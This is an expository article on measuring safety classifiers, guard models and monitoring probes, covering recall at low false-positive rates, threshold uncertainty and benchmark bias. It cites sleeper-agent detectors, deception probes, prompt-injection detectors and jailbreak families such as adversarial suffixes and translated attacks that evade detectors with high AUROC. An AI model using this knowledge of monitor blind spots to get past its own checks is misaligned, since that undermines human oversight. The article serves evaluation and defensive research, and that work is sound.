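Of the three classifiers, the double-spread classifier is the best at catching harm with few false alarms but the worst at catching nearly all of it. Catching nearly all harm matters more in a first filter like the one McKenzie and colleagues describe, because the larger model behind it can clear false alarms but never receives what the filter missed. With a 95% target, the lowest-scoring harmful examples set the threshold, so a few unusually subtle attacks in the test set can change the result a great deal.

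*Partial AUROC* averages recall over a range of false-positive rates, usually from zero to some limit $a$:

$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

The average weights every false-positive rate in the range equally, so with a limit of 5%, four-fifths of the weight is on rates above 1%. Some papers don't divide by $a$ or rescale the area in another way, so their figures can't be compared with this average.

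A plot can show low false-positive rates without any averaging if both axes are logarithmic, so that each tenfold change takes up the same length. Rates below 1% fill a hundredth of the width of an ordinary ROC plot, but three-fifths of the width of a logarithmic plot that runs from 0.001% to 100%. Two curves that look identical on the ordinary plot may therefore be far apart on the logarithmic one. The far left of the logarithmic plot needs careful reading, because a few benign examples can determine the whole shape of the curve there.

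### From privacy attacks to alignment classifiers

The argument for these measures reached AI safety from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a trained model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected that most researchers judged these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. Carlini's team trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, held back another 25,000, and ran a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on a picture is low. The attack was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But on the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, which it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% its recall was zero. It was right every time on the 1% with the highest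 error, but recognising non-members is of little use to an attacker.

The paper also compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. The two are equally accurate, but only A seriously threatens anyone's privacy. AUROC also misses this difference. If the users A is certain about are all members, they rank above every non-member, and the other members rank above a non-member half the time. This gives an AUROC of 50.05%, even closer to chance than the "about 51%" in the paper.

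Recall at a low false-positive rate clearly distinguishes attack A from guessing only if the rate is low enough. A's recall is about 0.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is twice what guessing would give, and about 0.101% at a rate of 0.001%, which is a hundred times what guessing would give. Carlini and colleagues mainly asked for the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, and treated recall at a single low rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. They noted that many areas of computer security already designed for low false-positive rates, and privacy research has since followed. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes recall at a low false-positive rate as the usual way to assess such attacks.

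A LessWrong post, *PSA*, made the same case for classifiers that detect misaligned AI systems. It responded to an Anthropic blog post on detecting sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger sets off bad behaviour. The blog post compared its classifiers by AUROC, and nearly all of them scored between 97% and 99%. Its plots of false-positive rates below 5% let readers estimate recall at 1% but not at 0.1%, so someone with a new method would have had little to compare it with. The LessWrong post asked researchers to report recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to use logarithmic axes. The Anthropic researchers agreed in a reply and supplied the new plot and a table of recall figures.

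The analogy with privacy holds only in part. *PSA* bases it on the importance of rare events in both fields. But an attacker who exposes one person in a thousand with certainty has succeeded, while a safety classifier that catches only that share of harmful prompts has failed, however certain it is. In moderation, a low false-positive rate matters because nearly all users are harmless and each false alarm disturbs one of them. This is a reason to measure recall at the rate those users, or the reviewers who check the flags, can tolerate, rather than at the lowest rate the data allow. The tolerable rate may be 1% for one system and 0.01% for another.

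### What written reasoning did to recall

The most detailed demonstration for safety classifiers is the October 2025 study by Chegini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple. They asked whether a guard model should write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Earlier work had reported that this improved guard models on the standard metrics.

The researchers tested nine models on safety. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on GuardReasoner, a public dataset whose examples include written reasoning. Five were general models used without fine-tuning: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The other three, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, reason by default. To turn reasoning off in these three, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of the output. In both modes,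 they supplied the opening of a short structured answer, up to where the label belongs, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that point. With reasoning on, they did this after the model had written its reasoning.

These are the results for the fine-tuned classifier, with the figure for written reasoning before the slash and the figure without it after.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR (%) |
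|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 92.6 / 86.7 | 0.945 / 0.972 | 27.3 / 63.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4 / 66.6 | 0.921 / 0.950 | 19.0 / 42.1 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 87.5 / 87.2 | 0.926 / 0.935 | 22.4 / 53.4 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 90.4 / 89.2 | 0.935 / 0.955 | 23.7 / 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 75.1 / 65.4 | 0.826 / 0.824 | 6.1 / 21.2 |
| BeaverTails | 77.3 / 75.0 | 0.842 / 0.863 | 8.4 / 30.7 |
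| SafeRLHF | 64.5 / 66.0 | 0.667 / 0.696 | 1.9 / 13.0 |
| HarmBench | 70.9 / 83.4 | 0.710 / 0.879 | 0.0 / 21.2 |
| XSTest | 84.8 / 95.7 | 0.894 / 0.973 | 0.0 / 78.2 |
| Average, weighted by size | 80.6 / 76.9 | 0.855 / 0.884 | 13.8 / 40.0 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on six of the nine test sets but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate on all nine. Average recall was 32.2% with reasoning and 54.8% without at a false-positive rate of 3%, and the gap narrowed at 5%, where recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. The relative gap was widest at 0.1%, where recall was 3.7% with reasoning and 19.8% without. Joining these points with straight lines gives a partial AUROC up to 5% of roughly 0.26 with reasoning and 0.48 without.

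AUROC was a sound guide for choosing between these two modes, but accuracy, which the researchers measured at the default threshold of 0.5, was misleading. AUROC was higher without reasoning on every test set except the WildGuardTest responses, where the two modes were almost equal. On OpenAI Moderation, the reported accuracy, recall and false-positive rate imply that about 31% of the examples were harmful. Without reasoning, the classifier caught 74.9% of these at a false-positive rate of 5%, which gives an accuracy of about 89%, compared with 81.4% with reasoning at the default threshold. On this test set, at least, reasoning appeared to help because the default threshold was a poor fit for the classifier without reasoning.

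AUROC and recall did give different rankings in the study's second task, detecting answers that a source document does not support. Reasoning raised the average AUROC of Lynx-8B, a model built for that task, from 0.843 to 0.876, but lowered its recall at 1% FPR from 46.5% to 35.4%. The two ROC curves cross between false-positive rates of 3% and 5%.

In the safety tests, the other eight models also had higher average recall at 1% FPR without reasoning, though by very different margins. QwQ-32B averaged 31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% with it, while the untuned eight-billion-parameter Llama averaged 31.8% and 29.5%. Fine-tuning that Llama model raised its recall without reasoning by 8.2 percentage points and lowered its recall with reasoning by 15.7. There are exceptions on single test sets, such as AegisSafetyTest, where K2-Think's recall was 40.9% with reasoning and 28.4% without.

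Each recall figure in the study uses a threshold fitted to the benign examples of one test set. An operator would have one threshold for all kinds of text, so the 40.0% average is useful for comparing modes but isn't the recall to expect in deployment.

### Confident errors and tied scores

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to how reasoning changes the scores. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for many of its mistakes. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the score. In one example from an untuned Llama model, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless ToxicChat prompt rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over many false positives, the score climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. Some of that climb comes from selecting false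 positives, which are by definition benign examples that ended with high scores. The difference between the score distributions with and without reasoning is better evidence.

Extreme scores don't lower recall at a fixed false-positive rate if the ranking stays the same, as Na notes in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026). Recall falls when benign examples score as high as the true detections or higher. At a 1% limit, a few such examples are enough. If 11 of 1,000 benign prompts score 0.99 or more, the classifier misses every harmful prompt that scores below 0.99. On XSTest, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning caught 97.4% of harmful responses at a false-positive rate of 17.9%, but only 2.6% at a rate of 5%.

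Ties can produce the same collapse. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, and scores that are very close to 1 may all round to exactly 1. Suppose 3% of benign examples and 60% of harmful ones have a score of 1. No threshold gives a false-positive rate between zero and 3%, so "recall at 1% FPR" depends on how the software deals with the gap:

- If the rate must not exceed 1%, the threshold goes above 1 and recall is zero.
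- If the software draws a straight line across the gap, which amounts to flagging a random third of the tied examples, recall is 20%.
- If it takes the 99th percentile of the benign scores as the threshold and flags everything at or above it, recall is 60%, but the false-positive rate is really 3%.

The scores are the same in all three cases. A paper that reports recall at a strict limit should therefore state its rule for ties, or at least give the actual false-positive rate at its threshold. Using the difference between the two logits as the score, instead of converting it to a probability, preserves distinctions that rounding near 1 would erase.

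Confidence stated in words also produces many ties. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the stated confidence with the token probability from the same prompt. Without reasoning, average recall at 1% FPR was 10.0% for stated confidence and 30.6% for token probabilities. On XSTest, the figures were 0% and 94.9%. The two scores still ranked examples similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but a correlation over the whole test set reveals little about the few highest-scoring benign examples, which determine recall at 1% FPR. Reasoning raised average recall to 15.5% for stated confidence and lowered it to 16.8% for token probabilities.

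### Remedies and later tests

One remedy was to average the scores from the two modes. For example, a benign prompt might score 0.99 with reasoning and 0.40 without, while a harmful one scores 0.95 and 0.70. Reasoning alone gives the benign prompt the higher score, but the averages, 0.70 and 0.83, rank the two correctly. Averaging worked well in some of the tests for unsupported answers. On a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 70.6% with reasoning, 26.6% without it and 79.2% with the average. For safety, averaging gave little or no gain. Across the five general models, its recall ranged from 3.1 percentage points below to 1.3 points above that of the mode without reasoning, and it also requires all the compute used for reasoning. The paper gives no combined result for the fine-tuned safety classifier, which had lost the most recall.

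Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped when reasoning was on. It raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Overall, the models still did better without reasoning.

The general models in this study date from 2024 and the reasoning models from 2025, so newer ones might behave differently. Two papers from the summer of 2026 have similar results, but neither isolates the effect of reasoning on recall. Na compared a label-only classifier of 395 million parameters with a reasoning guard trained on the same examples. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 44.8% of harmful examples and the reasoning guard 10.1%, though their different architectures could account for some of the gap. Na also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which one Llama model learned to answer with or without reasoning,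 but reported only F1 for it. The two scores were practically equal (81.35 and 81.42).

The second paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), examined a guard that reads both images and text. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. If the software also computed the probabilities in that format, many of those scores would be exact ties, and part of the lost recall would come from rounding rather than from the model itself.

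The evidence on fine-tuned guards from these three papers is also not fully independent. One person wrote both of the later two, and all of the fine-tuned reasoning guards were trained on examples from GuardReasoner or its successor for images. The results from the eight models that Chegini and colleagues tested without fine-tuning are better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on that training data.

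## How many benign examples a low false-positive rate needs

Recall at 1% FPR uses every harmful example in a test set but only a few of the benign ones. With 200 benign prompts, the threshold is the second-highest benign score, and the other 199 scores matter only by falling above or below it. Another sample of 200 would have a different second-highest score, so the measured recall could change a lot even with the same classifier and harmful prompts.

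### How far off the threshold can be

If the threshold is set at a benign prompt's score, the true false-positive rate is the share of all benign traffic that scores at least as high. For a randomly drawn benign prompt, this rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since one prompt in ten comes from the top-scoring tenth of traffic, one in a hundred from the top hundredth, and so on. The rates for the 200 benign prompts therefore behave like 200 random points between 0 and 1, and the rate at the second-highest score is the second-smallest point.

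Statisticians call the $k$-th value in a sorted sample an order statistic. If the threshold $T$ is the $k$-th highest of $n$ benign scores, and the scores have no ties, then

$$\text{true FPR at } T \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n-k+1)$$

In the example, this distribution is Beta(2, 199). Its mean is 2/201, so on average the threshold gives almost exactly the intended 1%. But the true false-positive rate is between about 0.1% and 2.8% in 95% of samples, and it is more than double the intended rate in about 9% of them. The formula does not depend on the classifier, so a better classifier does not narrow this range.

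The effect on recall depends on the classifier. If scores for benign and harmful examples follow bell curves with equal spreads and the AUROC is 0.95, recall is 50% at a true false-positive rate of exactly 1%. When the threshold for that rate is set using 200 benign examples, recall ranges from about 24% to 66%.

| Benign examples | Score that sets the threshold | True FPR in 95% of samples | Recall |
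|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest | 0.03% to 3.6% | 12% to 70% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 0.12% to 2.8% | 24% to 66% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.48% to 1.7% | 40% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.81% to 1.2% | 47% to 53% |

These ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the threshold. Sampling 200 harmful prompts adds an error of only about 7 percentage points either way. AUROC varies much less because it uses every pair of a harmful and a benign prompt. With 200 of each, this classifier's measured AUROC would usually be between 0.93 and 0.97.

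The relative error in the false-positive rate depends almost entirely on $k$, the number of benign examples at or above the threshold. When $k$ is 10, the true rate is usually between half and 1.7 times the intended one. That holds for a 1% rate on 1,000 examples and for a 0.1% rate on 10,000.

### Keeping the rate under a limit

An operator who has promised to keep false alarms under 1% needs a threshold that is rarely too low, which is a stricter requirement than being right on average. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the usual practice. They generated 1,000 datasets with about 500 examples each from the class whose errors they wanted to limit, and for each dataset chose the threshold that kept the measured error rate on that class to 5%. The true rate was below 5% for only about half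 of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

Their remedy is a form of Neyman-Pearson classification, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing. It aims to make one kind of error as rare as possible while keeping the other within a fixed limit. For a safety classifier, that means catching as much harm as possible without exceeding a limit $a$ on the false-positive rate. Researchers had studied such classifiers since the early 2000s, but Tong and colleagues offered a procedure that works with any classifier that produces scores.

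The procedure sets aside $m$ benign examples that played no part in training. It then calculates, for each possible threshold, the chance that the true rate is over the limit. With the threshold at the $r$-th highest benign score, this happens when fewer than $r$ of the $m$ examples come from the top share $a$ of benign traffic. The chance is

$$v(r) = \sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{i}\, a^i\, (1-a)^{m-i}$$

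The operator chooses a tolerable chance of failure $d$, such as 5%, and takes the largest $r$ for which $v(r)$ is at most $d$.

With 1,000 benign examples and a limit of 1%, $v(5)$ is about 2.9% and $v(6)$ is 6.6%, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. At this threshold the true false-positive rate averages 0.5%, and at that rate the bell-curve classifier catches 40% of harmful prompts instead of 50%. A larger calibration set lets the operator run closer to the limit. With 10,000 examples, the threshold would be the 84th-highest score and recall would be about 47%.

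### The smallest sample that can work

The strictest threshold the procedure can choose is the highest benign score. The true rate there exceeds $a$ only if none of the $m$ examples came from the top share $a$, and the chance of that is $(1-a)^m$. Requiring this to be at most $d$ gives the minimum sample:

$$m \ge \frac{\log d}{\log(1-a)}$$

At 95% confidence ($d = 0.05$), the minimums are as follows.

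| Limit on the false-positive rate | Benign examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With fewer examples, the guarantee doesn't hold for any threshold taken from the benign scores. Even with the minimum number, recall may be too low to be useful. With 299 examples, the threshold is set by the highest benign score, so one odd prompt can push it above most of the harmful scores.

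An operator with too few benign examples can instead set the threshold by assuming a shape for the score distribution. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) use a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the class to protect, fewer than the 59 needed to limit that class's error rate to 5%. They assume that the measurements in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and calculate the threshold from the fitted curves. This would be risky for a safety classifier at very low false-positive rates, because the threshold would depend on the far tail of the benign scores, where there are few or no examples to check the assumed shape against.

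The same arithmetic can check a threshold that is already fixed. If a test on $n$ fresh benign examples produces no false alarms, the true false-positive rate $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because $(1-p)^n$ falls to 5% when $p$ is close to $3/n$. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 benign prompts may therefore still have a false-positive rate of almost 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited the formula to Hanley. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

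If a classifier raises no false alarms on about 3,000 benign examples, that is enough to show that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Any false alarms raise the number of examples needed. With three, it takes about 7,750 examples to show the same thing, even though the measured rate is then only 0.04%.

### What counts as an independent example

These calculations assume that the benign examples are drawn independently from the benign traffic the classifier will see in use, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. A threshold set on a benchmark of neatly written questions may exceed the target false-positive rate on real users' prompts, however many questions the benchmark has. The same can happen if the traffic changes after the threshold is set.

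Near-duplicates break the assumption even when they resemble real traffic. A hundred versions of one question, with only a name changed, will usually get almost the same score. If that score is low, they show that one kind of prompt does not trigger false alarms, but they show little about other kinds. Counting them as 100 examples makes the sample seem much more informative than it is. The same applies to successive turns of one conversation and to repeated runs of one task.

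Counting related examples as independent can make the upper bound on the false-positive rate far too low. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, built software that screens plans for editing human genomes before a laboratory carries them out. In testing, it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans were independent, the true rate of wrongful refusals would be below 1.03% with 95% confidence. But 280 of the plans came from one template and differed only in the name of the gene, and the other eight came from two more templates. Treating the three templates as the independent units raises the upper bound to 63.2%.

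Ali and colleagues report both figures and consider the effective number of units closer to three than to 288. They add that even the larger bound is not guaranteed to hold in deployment, because they generated the plans from templates rather than sampling researchers' actual submissions. Adding more variants of the same templates would not fix this.

### A policy that abstained

Gao applies the minimum-sample rule to probes that monitor AI agents, and counts tasks or cases instead of individual scores. A case can contain many scores, so Gao uses the highest score among its safe attempts as its benign value. The system raises an alarm only on scores strictly above the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid when scores tie. The table shows the thresholds for a 5% false-positive limit in four tests. The second column shows what a simple 95th-percentile rule would give, and the last shows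 the 95% upper confidence bound on the true false-positive rate at the chosen threshold.

| Independent benign units | Percentile rule | Certified threshold | Upper bound on true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 | 18th highest | 12th highest | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 2nd highest | 4.7% |
| 69 | 3rd highest | Highest | 4.2% |
| 23 | Highest | None | None |

The last row comes from ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that operate web applications. Gao used tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and trained a probe to predict before each browser action whether the task would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.874. The test data contained 2,237 scored moments, but they came from 173 runs of a much smaller number of task templates. The separate calibration set had only 23 independent benign templates.

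A 5% limit needs 59 units and a 10% limit needs 29, so the 23 available units were too few to certify either. They would have supported a limit of about 12%. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the system never raised an alarm. Gao reports the resulting 0% false-positive rate as an abstention, not a success. A results table listing only "0% false positives" would not have shown that the threshold was infinite.

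A certificate applies only to new cases like those in the calibration set. In another of Gao's tests, a threshold certified for a 10% limit produced a rate of 18.7% on the test data. Each certificate also covers only one threshold, so an operator who certifies thresholds for many models or user groups at 95% confidence should expect about one in twenty to exceed its limit.

### Four benign proteins

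In a separate experiment, BioFirewall tests a classifier that scores proteins for their resemblance to toxins. The inputs are protein sequences instead of conversations, but the threshold works the same way. The test set had 482 toxins and 362 harmless proteins. Each harmless protein flagged adds 0.276 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so a rate of exactly 1% was impossible. Ali and colleagues chose the nearest available rate, 1.105%, at which the classifier flagged four harmless proteins and caught 72% of the toxins. With three false positives, the most that keeps the rate below 1%, it caught 71%.

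Those two results are close, but both come from one sample. The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data and repeats the calculation on each. They resampled whole clusters of similar proteins so that near-duplicates would not make the result look too certain. The 95% interval for recall ran from 43% to 89%. They call a 1% threshold "correspondingly unstable" when it rests on about four harmless examples. Even if all 362 proteins were independent, the Beta formula would give a range of 0.3% to 2.4% for the true false-positive rate. With 362 examples, only a threshold at the highest benign score could have been certified to meet a 1% limit, because a threshold at the second-highest score needs 473.

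The uncertainty also prevented Ali and colleagues from determining whether the classifier recognised what a protein does or merely its mix of amino acids. They trained a version that was meant to ignore the mix and compared it with a simple classifier that used only the mix. The first had an AUROC of 0.985, with an interval from 0.973 to 0.993, and its advantage over the simple classifier was clear. At the 1.105% false-positive rate, however, its recall was 53.9%, with an interval from 2% to 91%, against 56.2% for the simple classifier. The interval was this wide because the bootstrap chose a new threshold for each sample, and a few harmless proteins could move it a long way. The data were good enough to compare the two rankings overall, but not recall at about 1% FPR.

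### Reading a published figure at 0.1%

When a paper reports recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the number of benign examples is the first thing to check. With 1,000, only one can be a false positive, so the threshold depends on a single example. With BioFirewall's 362, the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.28%, so recall at 0.1% would be recall with no false positives, unless the software interpolates between points on the ROC curve. With 10,000, ten benign examples are at or above the threshold, and the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.17%.

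That estimate still assumes 10,000 independent examples, so readers need to know how many separate users, conversations or templates the examples came from. They also need to know whether the examples resemble the relevant traffic. A paper that fixes its threshold before testing gives stronger evidence if it also reports the false-positive rate measured at that threshold.

Any confidence interval for recall should include the uncertainty in the threshold, as BioFirewall's does. An interval calculated only from the number of harmful examples treats the threshold as exact. In the example with 200 benign and 200 harmful prompts, it would give a margin of error of about 7 points, even though uncertainty in the threshold alone can change recall by more than 20 points.

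Chegini and colleagues found that written reasoning lowered the fine-tuned classifier's recall at 1% FPR on all nine of their test sets. If reasoning were equally likely to raise or lower recall on each test set, and the results were independent, the chance of it lowering all nine would be 1 in 512. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than the recall on any one test set.

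## How the choice of test examples shapes both metrics

A larger sample gives a more precise AUROC or recall, but only for the kinds of examples in the test set. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the emails, web pages or records that an AI agent reads. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code. It caught 52.7% in customer-service records adapted from τ-bench, and 2.1% in AgentDojo, which simulates an office and banking assistant. Liu reset the threshold for each benchmark, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the gap.

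Both metrics compare harmful scores with benign scores, so a change to either group can move them.

### Easy and hard benign examples

Suppose the benign prompts in a test set are all hard, such as harmless questions about poisons or hacking, and the classifier's AUROC on this set is 0.80. In the bell-curve model with equal spreads, $\mu/\sqrt{2} = 0.842$, so the harmful mean is $\mu = 1.190$. The threshold that flags 1% of the benign prompts is 2.326, and recall at that threshold is $\Phi(1.190 - 2.326)$, or 13%.

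Now add nine easy benign prompts for every hard one, such as requests for recipes, and suppose they all score below every harmful prompt. A random benign prompt is hard with probability 0.1 and easy with probability 0.9, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.98$$

Recall also rises, even though the classifier gives every original prompt the same score as before. The easy prompts never cause false positives, so all the allowed false positives can come from the hard ones, and 1% of the enlarged set is 10% of the hard prompts. The threshold therefore falls to 1.282, and recall becomes $\Phi(1.190 - 1.282)$, or 46%.

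In general, let $h$ be the share of benign prompts that are hard, $A$ the AUROC on the hard prompts alone, and $R(a)$ the recall on them at a false-positive rate of $a$. Then, as long as $a$ is no larger than $h$,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - h(1-A), \qquad \text{recall}_{\text{mixed}}(a) = R(a/h)$$

| Share of benign prompts that are hard | AUROC | Hard prompts flagged at 1% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
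|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 1% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 2% | 19% |
| 25% | 0.95 | 4% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.98 | 10% | 46% |
| 2% | 0.996 | 50% | 88% |

If only one benign prompt in a hundred were hard, the system could flag all the hard prompts and all the harmful ones and still achieve 100% recall at 1% FPR. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) describes adding easy cases as a possible way to cheat, because it raises AUROC with no real improvement in accuracy.

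The mixed result is still accurate if nine in ten of a deployment's benign prompts really are easy, and a test set of hard prompts alone would then greatly exaggerate the number of false alarms. But the false alarms would all affect people who ask hard questions, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, and the system would flag a tenth of those questions. An evaluator can show this by also reporting the false-positive rate on the hard prompts at the same threshold.

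It is hard to tell by reading examples which ones are easy for a detector. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2, another detector in Liu's comparison, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. But it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo's tools and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, though most people would find these outputs even more mundane than the emails. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

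### A threshold set on unrelated chat

Benign examples also affect reported recall when they are used only to set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deception by a language model. They set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, rather than on honest answers to the same tasks. Their reported recall was at least 96%, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026).

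Unrelated chat may be an easy comparison for such a probe. A task that gives a model a reason to lie might raise the probe's score even when the model answers honestly. Suppose that all the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, and that honest answers to these tasks score on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than chat (an invented figure). A threshold that flags 1% of chat and 96% of deceptive answers would then flag 20% of the honest answers. Raising the threshold to flag only 1% of those honest answers would reduce recall to 60%.

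When Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute replicated the study, they found another problem with the published figure. The released code that calibrated the threshold contained a discrepancy, and correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. The correction concerns the calibration code, so it doesn't show how the probe would perform with a threshold set on honest answers.

### Averages over kinds of harm

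Most test sets mix several kinds of harm. Let $w_f$ be the share of the harmful examples that belong to family $f$. If an evaluator compares every family with the same benign examples and uses one threshold for all of them, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_f w_f\,\text{AUROC}_f, \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_f w_f\,\text{recall}_f$$

This follows from the definitions, because drawing a random harmful example is the same as drawing a family with probability $w_f$ and then drawing an example from that family.

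A classifier can miss every example of one kind of attack without much effect on its pooled AUROC or recall, if that kind makes up a small share of the harmful examples. Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.99 and recall of 83% at 1% FPR on 95% of the harmful examples, and ranks the other 5%, all from one kind of attack, below every benign prompt. The pooled AUROC is 0.94 and the pooled recall is 79%. Many published classifiers have worse figures than these, and a reader couldn't tell from them that one kind of attack always gets through.

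Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A collapsed lung is treated with a chest drain, and 80% of the positive cases in the test set already had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, and 0.77 on those that didn't. (Weighting the last two figures by their share of positive cases gives 0.91, so the three comparisons may not have used the same negative cases.) The model did worse on untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

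Guard-model benchmarks can be just as unbalanced. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guards on 79,331 examples from four datasets. Qwen Guard had the highest recall, at 84.0%, but it also flagged 46% of the benign examples. Its recall was 100% on one dataset but 54.5% on StrongREJECT, where the next four guards in the ranking caught every harmful example. StrongREJECT supplied only 154 of the 43,393 harmful examples, so the 70 that Qwen Guard missed lowered its pooled recall by less than 0.2 percentage points. Self-harm accounted for 173 harmful examples, so missing all of them would lower a guard's pooled recall by 0.4 points.

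One dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, supplied 73% of the harmful examples and all of the benign ones. Its labels come from an automatic toxicity score, and Harsh and colleagues counted text as harmful if it scored above 0.5. When they raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard flagged the same 53,000 or so examples, but its recall rose from 71.2% to 92.3% and its false-positive rate rose from about 25% to 58%. Both rose because the higher cut-off moved mildly toxic text, which guards often miss, from the harmful group to the benign group.

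### Twelve families of jailbreaks

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues' *Beyond AUROC* reports results separately for each attack family. It tests four detectors that use a model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's internal representations with those of stored examples, GradSafe uses gradients (the changes a training step would make to the model's weights), HiddenDetect uses hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe. Tehabsim and colleagues ran each detector on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks came from twelve published families of 19 to 500 prompts each. For the main results, they set the thresholds on about 1,000 real user prompts from ToxicChat and measured false positives on 500 others.

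These are some of MTK's results with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Type of attack | Chat model | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial suffix | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Translation into a less common language | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Evolved jailbreak templates | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Harmful request split into parts | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
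| Refinement by an attacking model | Llama 2 | 0.936 | 76.8% |

The last row has a slightly lower AUROC than the first but nearly seven times the recall. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, recall at the false-positive rates MTK produced would be 73% in the first row and 55% in the second.

On Llama 2, recall on the suffix attacks is so low because their scores cluster just below the threshold. This clustering isn't surprising, since the attacks in the released data all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix.

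Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether the result depended on that one request. They attached the published suffixes to 850 different harmful requests, and MTK's recall hardly changed, at 11.2% on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without the suffixes, MTK detected 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests, so the suffixes caused most of the misses.

Results like MTK's were common. Of the 16 combinations of detector and chat model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts on which AUROC was at least 0.85 but recall was below 20%. Excluding the suffix family left nine such combinations, and in eight of them the translated attacks showed this pattern.

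At a 1% false-positive rate, no detector averaged more than 41.6% recall across the twelve families. On Llama 3, the three detectors with the highest average AUROC ranked in reverse order on recall.

| Detector on Llama 3 | Average AUROC | Average recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% |

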